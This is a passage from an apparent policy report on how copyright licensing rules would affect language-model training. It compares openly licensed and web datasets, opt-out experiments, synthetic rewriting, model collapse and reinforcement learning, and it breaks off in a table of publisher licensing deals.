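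At every model size, the Comma mixture and Common Corpus trailed all the curated web collections. For the largest models, they stayed at the bottom of the ranking when the team left out any one of the 11 tests. Nemotron beat Comma's mixture by 14 points, while training on 1 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion raised the three best collections by only 3 to 5 points. But the choice of unlicensed text also matters a lot, since Nemotron beat the Pile by 10 points and the Pile beat Comma's mixture by 4. Much of what a developer would lose under an opt-in rule is therefore the benefit of several years' work on filtering the web.

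These results are less favourable to open text than the Comma results, for at least three reasons. The 11 tests do not include programming, where Comma did best. The competing datasets include modern web collections instead of the ones available in 2023. And the team tuned its settings on two web collections, so the settings may suit web text better than patents and court decisions.

A smaller experiment by Kandpal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections, few enough that no collection would run out. The model trained on FineWeb, a general web collection, averaged 43.7 per cent on the benchmarks, and the one trained on Comma's mixture averaged 40.8. Their scores were level on ARC and MMLU, but the FineWeb model led by about 8 points on both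 HellaSwag and PIQA. The weakness in everyday knowledge therefore appears even when a developer has plenty of open text.

### What synthetic and reasoning text adds

MixtureVitae was the exception among the nine collections compared. Its rank rose with model size, from eighth for the smallest models to seventh, fifth and then fourth for the largest. A developer who tested it only at the smallest size would probably have dropped it.

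The climb comes from its scores on individual tests. The table gives results for the models with 1.7 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, ARC-Easy has simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge, and COPA asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

| Test (per cent) | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma mixture | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
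| MMLU | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| ARC-Easy | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
| HellaSwag | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| PIQA | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| COPA | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 57 | 56 | 50 | 47 |

MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu overall because it does well on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Across the other nine tests it averages 59 per cent against FineWeb-Edu's 64, and without CommonsenseQA it falls from fourth to seventh. Most of these small models score close to chance on the two tests, which is 25 per cent for MMLU and 20 per cent for CommonsenseQA. Nezhurina and colleagues think scores on these tests depend strongly on training text that looks like questions and instructions, which MixtureVitae has a lot of, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format.

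*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which holds 211 billion tokens, and reports results on skills that the 11 tests leave out. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on MixtureVitae scored 53 per cent. The model trained on Comma's mixture scored 6, and those trained on web collections scored 2 or 3. On MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems, the scores were 38 for MixtureVitae, 22 for Comma's mixture and 1 or less for the web collections. The MixtureVitae model also beat SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, which scored 31 on GSM8K and 35 on MBPP.

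The team then trained models on 100 billion tokens with parts of the collection missing. Removing the instruction, reasoning and maths text cut the GSM8K score from 47 to 3 per cent, while removing the web text cut it only to 41. The instruction text includes GSM8K's own practice questions and many similar problems, which should help on that test. But the team also checked for leaked test questions, and scores remained similar after they removed every test question that overlapped with the training text.

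It is less clear that MixtureVitae would comply with a strict opt-in rule. Besides text with explicit open licences, it includes government web pages that carry no licence, on the argument that using them is low-risk and probably fair. It also includes YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence records were unreliable. Its synthetic text comes from openly licensed models, but a licence on a model's weights doesn't cover the text the model learned from, so the skills that made MixtureVitae competitive may have come indirectly from unlicensed writing. Kandpal and colleagues left out all synthetic text because its legal status is unsettled.

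### Removing the sites that opted out

These collections approximate an opt-in rule. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested something closer to an opt-out rule. They began with FineWeb-Edu and deleted every page from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages archived years before the site objected. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on the full collection and one trained on the reduced collection, with everything else equal.

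They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with text whose owners had opted out and one without it. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with the opted-out text averaged 42.5 per cent, and the model trained without it averaged 42.8. The second model's small lead is noise, because it comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-choice test on which both models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the other nine tests, the second model was about 0.3 points behind.

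The team next removed another 1,158 news sites, which held about 4 per cent of the tokens, to simulate every news publisher opting out. The average score was 42.6. The score didn't drop even on questions about politics and recent changes in the world, where newspapers ought to help. Gaps appeared only on questions drawn from tables and lists, and on false claims written to deceive a model.

Because separate runs are expensive, Fan and colleagues also took a model trained only on permitted pages and continued its training with some opted-out pages put back, one subject at a time. In the longer version, the model had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. Medical pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. This is modest evidence of a medical gain, since it comes from two tests in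 one run. News and science pages had no consistent effect on tests in those subjects. In the shorter version, which used 100 billion tokens, medical pages raised the score on health and science claims by 0.6 points but lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4.

Medicine may have stood out partly because so much medical text was missing. Among the 50 largest sites that had opted out, medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central, held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news sites and 1.4 billion for maths and science sites.

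Apertus, a family of Swiss models of up to 70 billion parameters, followed the same rule at a larger scale (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The team checked which sites block AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from all the web archives it used, back to 2013. English lost more tokens than other languages. Microsoft also left out sites that had opted out when it trained MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026 on 30 trillion tokens. These projects show that large models are feasible under an opt-out rule, but measuring the data compliance gap would require an equally large model trained with the excluded pages included.

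### Norwegian books and newspapers

Norway's government asked a similar question after publishers objected to the use of their work in language models. The culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The National Library, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers, led a project called Mímir with two universities. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

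The team assembled a base collection of 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports, code and out-of-copyright books. An extended collection of 82 billion words added books and newspapers that publishers control, plus enough foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks. Four were trained on the base or the extended collection, either from scratch or starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Nine more continued the base model's training on a particular kind of protected text, and the last four were versions of the first four trained to follow instructions.

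| Text added to the base collection | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Everything (the extended collection) | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Almost all of the gain came from newspapers, although they contained only half as many words as the books. Fiction lowered the overall score but led to more varied writing, which may count for too little in the tests. De la Rosa and colleagues say that Norwegian needs better tests of creative writing and plot understanding.

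These percentages probably overstate the value of some kinds of text. The models in the lower four rows of the table trained for 10,000 more steps than their base model, so some of their gain may come from the extra training. In the top row, the extended and base models trained for the same number of steps, but the extended model had about twice as many distinct words to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the quality of publishers' text from its quantity.

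Protected Norwegian text made very little difference when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B. Instruction training with only about 5,000 examples also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models. The team offers two explanations for the Mistral result. A model of that size may gain little from more text once it has learned from enough, or Mistral may already have been trained on similar material. Nobody outside the company can check the second explanation because the company doesn't publish its training data.

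The team also found that permission to use text can change. After it shared its results, some rights holders asked for a new interpretation of the agreements under which the library had used their newspapers. The team couldn't release the original models, so it removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed about as well.

### What commercial models know about pirated books

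Experiments like these are too expensive to repeat with the largest commercial models, so Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used a natural experiment in *Cloze Encounters*. They tested models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 12,916 books. About half were in Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books that a programmer had put online for AI training. In each question, the model had to supply a character's name that had been removed from a short passage.

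Jia and Nagaraj used publication year to estimate how access to a book through Books3 affects a model's knowledge of it. Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would mislead, because famous books may be more likely to be included and also have more web pages about them. The piracy site that supplied Books3 was especially active in some years, so a book's publication year strongly predicts whether it is in the set. If publication year affects a model's knowledge only through Books3, differences between years show the effect of access. That assumption could fail, for example if people wrote more online about books from some years than from others.

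One study found that a book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent in OpenAI's models and by 7 to 9 per cent in Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. These increases are relative to each model's usual score, not percentage points. The study detected no effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The gain was larger for less popular books, presumably because models can learn about popular ones from reviews, summaries and quotations.

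In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects to calling this a gain in performance. He points out that other researchers had used the same missing-name test to detect memorisation. In his view, recalling a name from a passage is almost no evidence of whether a model can summarise, reason or follow instructions. This is a good objection to broad claims about what pirated books are worth, but the study is still informative about a narrower loss, knowledge of particular works. A model trained without a little-known novel will be worse at answering questions about it, which matters to a student or a publisher's editor.

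### Why an 8 per cent cut says little about a 95 per cent cut

Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent of the text and found almost no loss of general ability. There are good reasons to expect that removing 95 per cent would cause a loss much more than twelve times as large.

The models trained on 100 billion tokens from a collection of well over a trillion, so even after filtering there was far more text than they needed. The experiment measured the effect of a slightly different mixture, with a slightly smaller share of news and science pages and a slightly larger share of personal blogs. It couldn't have detected the effect of a shortage. A strict opt-in rule would change the mixture drastically and leave large models short of text.

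Facts also survive small cuts to the training data because many pages repeat them. If a rule removes a share c of all pages at random, and k pages state a given fact, the chance that at least one of them remains is 1 − cᵏ.

| Pages that state the fact | Chance it survives an 8% cut | Chance it survives a 95% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 40% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% |

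A small cut to the training data leaves nearly all facts in place, while a large one removes most obscure facts but keeps the well-known ones. The calculation overstates how much a model would still learn, because a fact usually has to appear several times before a model learns it, and because owners don't opt out at random. If most health sites block crawlers in the same year, every page containing a particular medical detail can disappear at once. This is one reason to expect specialist knowledge to decline first, as it did in the experiment with medical pages, and it fits the finding that Books3 mattered most for less popular books.

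Republished copies further reduce the effect of small cuts. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with the *New York Times*, which had opted out. These made up 0.354 per cent of the full collection and 0.267 per cent after the cut, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining documents were articles that people had reposted on blogs or other sites. A rule requiring developers to trace each passage to its original owner would remove these copies too, and the loss would probably be greater than any of these experiments measured.

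### Small models can hide a loss

Most of the models in the controlled experiments have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and may be too weak to benefit from the text excluded from their training. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about facts in *Times* articles. Their model trained on all the data answered 28.9 per cent correctly, and the one trained only on data that complied with opt-outs answered 27.5 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 24.4 per cent at half a billion parameters to 36.4 per cent at 7 billion, so this kind of knowledge starts to show only in larger models.

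Tests of whether models remember books follow the same pattern. Access to Books3 helped the large Llama model but not the small one. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI's models recognised 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher Tim O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored 82 at recognising paywalled passages, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The much smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no sign of knowing them. In the comparison of nine collections, the differences between collections also grew with model size.

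Other evidence suggests that the loss may shrink with more training. Fan and colleagues found smaller differences between subjects after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion, and in Norway, publishers' text gave almost no advantage when training began from a well-trained model. A larger model can absorb more rare knowledge, but it can also learn general skills from whatever text remains. It is unknown which effect is stronger at a trillion parameters, and the models in these experiments were far smaller than that.

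The tests are also dated. MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA consist of short multiple-choice questions, while companies now sell models that work on software for hours at a time. That kind of work depends heavily on post-training, which most of these comparisons leave out. A model that is weaker after pretraining might catch up during months of reinforcement learning, or the weakness might limit what the later training can achieve.

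### Which abilities suffer under which rule

The results for opt-in and opt-out seem to contradict each other, probably because the people who give permission differ from those who refuse it. Comma did well on science and programming but badly on everyday situations. Respecting opt-outs left general ability intact but removed some medical knowledge.

Open licences are common where an institution or community expects them, as with research papers and much code. People who post about repairing a bicycle rarely choose a licence or block crawlers, so an opt-in rule excludes their posts, while an opt-out rule keeps them. Newspapers and health publishers block crawlers because they have revenue to protect and the staff to do it.

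Stack Exchange users' answers carry an open licence, so Kandpal and colleagues used them for more than an eighth of Comma's training. Fan and colleagues removed the site's text because it blocks AI crawlers. A developer who had to use only openly licensed text and also respect crawler blocks would lose one of the best sources of technical questions and answers on the web.

An opt-in rule would therefore fit the argument that licensing slows general models more. It would remove the varied, informal writing that helps a chatbot deal with ordinary life, but leave plenty of patents, court decisions, research papers and code for specialised models. The limited evidence so far suggests that an opt-out rule at today's level of blocking would hardly change general ability, and would do the most harm to developers who want a model for medicine or for one newspaper's archive.

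In the Norwegian results, developers who built a narrow, Norwegian model from scratch gained almost 7 per cent from protected books and newspapers. Those who adapted Mistral 7B could leave those texts out with little loss, but they relied on a general model that someone else had already trained on text of unknown origin.

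## Synthetic data and learning from checkable tasks

A developer who can't get enough permitted text can have a model rewrite the documents they hold, have it write new ones, or train a model on tasks that a program can check. Rewriting changes how facts are worded, and any facts it adds must come from the rewriting model. New documents pass on what the model that wrote them had already learned. Checking shows which of the model's own attempts worked, which is information that was in no document.

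### Rewriting documents

To rewrite a collection, a developer gives each document to a language model, called the generator, with an instruction such as "turn this into questions and answers". In an example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), the generator turns a sentence about the Delphi method, which the American military developed in the 1950s, into a question about the method's origin and a short answer. Training on both versions gives a model the same fact in two wordings, so it gains less from memorising either one.

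Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, measured the benefit of rewriting training text for *Kimi K2* (2025). It trained an early version of the model further on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested each result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8 per cent, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4 per cent, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9 per cent. Moonshot then used the method on other collections, but rewrote each at most twice. Its list of unsolved problems includes keeping the facts accurate and covering many kinds of source.

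Other developers have gone much further. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rewritten web pages, and most of the rest are rewritten code and text in languages other than English. Smaller developers can download rewritten text instead of making it. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70 per cent of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nvidia's published collections, which combine crawled pages with rewritten ones.

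Yu and Xiong tested most directly whether rewriting can replace missing text. They gave three models, with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. When a model stopped improving, they retrained the generator to produce text that the model had not yet learned, used the generator to rewrite the same documents again, and continued training the model. The table shows results for the largest model. The first two columns use the same 4 billion tokens of human text, and the last uses about 70 billion different tokens.

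| Test (per cent) | Repeated text | Rewritten text | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 39.8 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.5 | 44.2 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag | 52.1 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| PIQA | 70.1 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Average of all 9 tests | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

On average, rewriting 4 billion tokens did slightly better than collecting 70 billion. Yu and Xiong estimate that rewriting was worth 3.4 times as much fresh text as plain repetition was. The ratio was 5.2 for the smallest model and 3.7 for the middle one, so the advantage may shrink further in models hundreds of times larger.

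As a rough illustration, suppose an opt-in licensing rule leaves developers with the Common Pile's 2 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 6 trillion with repetition. If rewriting multiplied that by 3.4, they would have the equivalent of 20 trillion, about what a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs. The shortage would be much less severe, but a developer in a country without the rule could rewrite a far larger collection, so the gap between the two would remain.

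### What rewriting adds

Rewriting training text might help because the new wording is easier for a model to learn from, or because the generator adds facts from its own training. Only the first benefit would remain if developers had to use generators that had never been trained on unlicensed text.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, indirectly tested whether synthetic data helps mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. They varied the size of the generator and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten as mathematical word problems. Averaged over 12 tests, the models scored 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Training on DCLM, a well-filtered web collection, without any rewriting led to a score of 13.8. A 27-billion-parameter model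 contains far more knowledge than a 1-billion-parameter one, so if that knowledge were the main benefit, the larger generator should have led to clearly higher scores.

Yu and Xiong's results support the same conclusion. They trained their generator with a reward for staying faithful to the source, which raised the share of faithful questions and answers from 35 to 96 per cent. When they removed that reward, the rewritten text became less than half as useful.

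The format of the rewritten pages mattered more than the model that wrote them. Niklaus and colleagues found that pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia led to a score of 13.1, below DCLM's, while pages turned into tables, tutorials, lists of common questions or maths problems all beat DCLM. Variety also mattered. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the maths instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, finished only about two-thirds of its solutions, but models trained on its more varied text were better.

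Some of the gain comes from the format of the tests, because models that have read many questions and answers do better on question-and-answer tests, whatever they know. In these experiments, text rewritten as tables scored almost 19 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test, but only 7.7 on HellaSwag against DCLM's 9.3. Yu and Xiong's rewritten text also did worse than fresh text on HellaSwag and PIQA, although it did better on average. Both tests measure everyday common sense, and Comma, which was trained only on open text, was already weak on them. Rewriting patents as tutorials doesn't teach a model how people talk about their neighbours, so rewriting helps least in replacing the text that an opt-in rule would remove first.

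Developers of both general and narrow models can afford rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens, more than the whole cleaned collection behind Comma, in about 14,700 chip-hours, which would cost less than $30,000 at two dollars per chip-hour.

### Writing new text from scratch

A developer can also ask a model for text without giving it a document to work from. Microsoft's Phi models popularized this approach. Phi-1.5, released in 2023 with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mostly on textbooks that another model had written, and it matched the scores of much larger models. Later Phi models again included carefully chosen web pages. Hugging Face openly reproduced the approach with Cosmopedia, a collection of 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories.

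When a model writes a textbook on the laws of motion, it condenses what it read about motion in training. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI tested how much of the benefit of synthetic data comes from condensation. It trained small models on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion synthetic tokens. With Cosmopedia, an elaborate library of model-written textbooks, as the synthetic half, the average score on 14 tests was 47.1 per cent. With plain summaries of the same web pages it was 46.7, and with the web text repeated it was 45.5. A one-line instruction to summarise did almost as well as Cosmopedia. More careful rewriting of the same pages reached 49.2. DatologyAI sells data preparation, which gives it a reason to prefer rewriting to a method that anyone with a strong model can copy.

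Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models at Meta on different mixtures of generated and web text. Models trained only on generated textbooks predicted human text clearly worse than models trained on an unfiltered web crawl. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds crawl beat the crawl alone once the training text passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture of two-thirds textbooks did worse than the crawl alone. The advantage of the one-third mixture also seemed to shrink as models grew. Microsoft's own researchers acknowledged that training on this kind of text can leave a model with weak factual knowledge and a greater tendency to make up facts.

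For a developer under a licensing rule, the larger problem is where the generator's knowledge comes from. A generator trained only on open text has no modern novels or hobby forums to draw on, and a developer who uses one trained on everything is still using unlicensed writing indirectly.

### Model collapse

In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* that many people took as proof that training on synthetic data could not work. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse. It happens because models produce rare words and unusual ideas less often than people do, so each generation is trained on fewer of them, and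 mistakes accumulate.

The experiment discarded the human text after the first generation, which no developer would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the decline stopped. They also proved a similar result for linear regression, the simplest case, which fits a straight line to noisy data. The error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, that error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

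Experiments on real training text mostly support the reply. In the comparison of 1,000 models, Kang and colleagues saw no decline from rewritten text, though mixtures heavy in generated textbooks followed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. Niklaus and colleagues found that training only on rewritten text was worse than mixing it with web pages for all four formats they tested. The loss was 0.1 points for maths problems and 2.0, the largest, for tutorials.

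Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewritten text at about 30 per cent, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text. The baselines may explain part of the difference, since one team mixed its synthetic text with an unfiltered crawl and the other with high-quality pages.

Developers avoid model collapse by keeping enough human text in the mixture. Under a licensing rule, the share of synthetic text they can use therefore affects how much training the permitted human text can support. If synthetic text can make up a share s of the total, U tokens of human text support U/(1 − s) tokens of training. With 2 trillion tokens of open text, a share of 30 per cent gives about 2.9 trillion tokens, and a share of 80 per cent gives 10 trillion. Repeating the human text a few times would raise both figures. Synthetic text can extend the supply of permitted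 writing, but the total still depends on the size of that supply.

### How much unlicensed text lies behind the substitutes

Almost all of the synthetic text in current models comes from unlicensed writing, because developers mostly rewrite ordinary web pages and the models that generate the text were trained on similar pages. For Trinity Large, DatologyAI picked the source documents for its synthetic data from web collections. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 8.2 trillion training tokens, describes new synthetic data generated by both in-house models and other companies' open models.

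A legislature would need to decide whether rewriting an unlicensed page counts as using it. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, and a good generator changes the wording while keeping the facts. If a rule covered only the text in the final training set, a developer could rewrite the whole web and train on the result. The copying happens when the developer feeds the page to the generator, so a rule would have to cover that step to have much effect. Proving a violation would be hard, because the rewritten text may share no long run of words with the original.

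To use only permitted text, a team would train a generator on openly licensed text, teach it to follow rewriting instructions, have it rewrite openly licensed documents, and train a new model on the mix of original and rewritten text. The generator's size should not be a barrier. Kandpal and colleagues have already trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on openly licensed text. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from generators above about 1 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* reports only small gains above 3 billion.

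The instructions are harder to keep clean. SmolLM2 was the best generator in its class probably because Hugging Face had trained it on examples of rewriting, which developers usually get from stronger models. Yu and Xiong started from Ai2's OLMo 2 and checked its faithfulness with a version of Qwen 3 trained on 10,000 labels written by Google's Gemini. A team that wanted to stay clean could pay people to write the labels, but it would also have to replace the other models in the process.

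The nearest published attempt is SYNTH, a collection from the French start-up PleIAs. *It's All Training* (2026) explains how PleIAs generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 freely reusable Wikipedia articles and some openly licensed cookery pages. One model invents questions about each passage, and another writes an answer with its reasoning. A fifth of the questions have no good answer, so that a model trained on the collection learns to say so. The source articles held about 80 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the collection's size.

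PleIAs made SYNTH from cleanly licensed documents, but it relied on models trained on the wider web. It built the question writer on Google's Gemma 3, solved the arithmetic with Qwen 3, and trained its helper models on answers from a leading commercial model. The facts in SYNTH should mostly come from Wikipedia, but the skill of explaining and reasoning came from those outside models.

With that help, the small models did well for their size. PleIAs trained a model with 600 million parameters on SYNTH, and it scored 4.7 points below Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open-ended ones, after training on less than a hundredth as much text. An identical model trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, followed by ordinary post-training, scored 16 or 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple choice. The SYNTH model lagged on tests that reward broad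 knowledge of the web, such as ARC-Challenge and a geography test. Other teams have had less success with SYNTH. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of existing collections, its 2025 release scored 10.0, near the bottom, against 13.8 for DCLM.

GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, says PleIAs has also generated several million examples for answering questions from documents, and that these fully comply with European copyright law. Complying with that law's opt-out rule is easier than using only openly licensed text.

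Using a clean generator, one trained only on open text, looks feasible for rewriting, where the generator's own knowledge seems to matter little. It would mainly lower the quality of the instructions. A clean generator could also write textbooks from scratch, but these could contain only what it had learned from open text, which the developer already has.

### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not require example answers for the model to copy. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, even if they contain steps no person ever wrote. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

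The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far this approach can go in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. For one version, R1-Zero, it trained a base model directly on maths, coding and logic problems, without the usual human examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

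A few months later, Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human problems as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model invents small programming puzzles and solves them. The puzzles involve predicting a program's output, working out which input produced a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter checks every answer. The model earns a reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time, so the difficulty rises with its ability. Training on these coding puzzles also improved its mathematics. Again, it started from a model that Alibaba had pretrained on trillions of tokens.

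The starting model matters because a method that learns from successes needs the model to succeed sometimes. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, 81 per cent of the problems will produce at least one right answer. At one in a hundred, 15 per cent will, and at one in a thousand, only 1.6 per cent. The computing time spent on the other problems teaches the model almost nothing. A model with a poor start can work up from easier problems, as the puzzles in *Absolute Zero* are designed to allow, but this takes longer.

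Cursor's work on its coding model is direct evidence that pretraining on text and reinforcement learning complement each other. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, a general model, and continued its pretraining on mostly code before starting reinforcement learning. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it. The versions pretrained on more code did better after reinforcement learning. A rule that weakened pretraining would therefore also weaken the results of reinforcement learning, at least in part.

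Board games are an exception. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A game has a small set of legal moves, so even an untrained program playing at random finishes games and gets a result to learn from. Nobody has trained a language model this way, since random strings of words almost never form a correct proof or a working program.

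### Where there is something to check

How much reinforcement learning can replace depends on how much of a subject a program can mark.

| Field | What a program can check | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Final answers and formal proofs | Whether a problem is worth solving |
| Software | Whether code runs and passes its tests | Whether it does what the customer wanted |
| Board games | Every result | Very little |
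| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether an argument would persuade a judge |
| History | Dates and quotations | Whether an interpretation is sound |
| Medicine and care | Exam questions with set answers | Whether advice suits a frightened patient |

Developers are trying to extend rewards to the tasks in the right-hand column. For Kimi K2, Moonshot combined checkable rewards with rubrics, lists of criteria that the model uses to score its own answers to open-ended questions. This can make a model apply its standards more consistently. But its standards for a good legal argument or a kind reply came from human writing, and scoring its own answers gives it no new facts about law or patients.

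Models also learn little about the world from checkable tasks. Solving equations doesn't teach a model who wrote a novel or what a drug's side effects are. A developer could let the model look up such facts, but then the rules on using retrieved pages in answers would matter more than the rules on training.

### Would a shortage of text push developers towards reinforcement learning?

In the 2022 forum discussion, one participant feared that a shortage of text would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which the participant thought was more dangerous. Developers have since made that shift without any licensing rule, and some cited a shortage of text as a reason. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, opens by stating that the amount of available data limits pretraining, and it presents reinforcement learning as a way to keep improving models.

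In the same month, Nicholas Caputo of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He cited reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their largest pretraining runs and were turning to models that reason at length before answering. He warned that laws such as the EU AI Act, which single out models by the size of their training runs, would miss more of the progress, and that more companies might be able to compete. A licensing rule has a similar weakness because it applies to pretraining text and barely affects what comes after.

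Still, developers have not cut back on text. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and Trinity Large on 17 trillion, and Microsoft used about 30 trillion in 2026 before midtraining. Developers have added reinforcement learning to large pretrained models, which suggests that they value both. A licensing rule would make text more expensive and leave the price of checkable tasks about the same, so companies would probably shift some spending to those tasks. The shift might be modest, since they already have strong reasons to spend as much on reinforcement learning as they can use well.

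No leading company publishes how much of its progress comes from each stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the stages after pretraining with a growing share of recent gains, and R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME is one example. Such examples are a biased sample, because the most quoted tests are in maths and code, where rewards work best. They also hold the base model fixed. A company that starts with a better base model may get more from the same rewards, and the improvement would then come from both stages.

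### The effect on the comparison

The substitutes help general developers most in subjects where open text is already strong. The Common Pile has plenty of code, research papers and technical questions, and programs can check answers in the same fields. A company under an opt-in rule could combine open text with automatic checking and probably build a general model that was good at programming and mathematics but knew less than today's models about daily life, recent culture and minor books. If people want licensing to slow general AI because they fear systems that can write software or do research on their own, this is a serious weakness, since the rule would spare the abilities that worry them most.

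These substitutes help some narrow developers more than others. A firm that makes a programming assistant can use rewards as freely as a general developer can, and needs fewer kinds of task. A firm with a legal or historical tool has few checkable tasks, but it can rewrite its own documents as training data for a few thousand dollars or less. PleIAs used its method to adapt a model to telecommunications and reports large gains on tests in that field. It suggests the same approach for other subjects that have no example questions and answers.

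These narrow developers would still need a model to generate their data, and the good generators are general models trained on unlicensed text. An existing open model would be enough if the rule allows its continued use. A developer building the next general model could use the same generators but would also need new human text to mix with the synthetic data, and larger models need more of that text.

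## Buying licences and commissioning new text

A developer that has repeated and rewritten all the text it is allowed to use can still buy more, by licensing existing works or hiring people to write new ones. AI companies already do both, and some prices are public, but they have mostly bought text for particular purposes rather than to fill a whole pretraining set.

### What AI companies have licensed

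Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public-relations firm, included more than 40 deals by late November 2026. It gives prices for only about one in five, and most of those prices come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed. Quartz (2026) adds figures for academic publishers. The table shows the main disclosed deals.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Term |
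|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (*Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*) | OpenAI | More than $250 million in total | Five years from 2024 |
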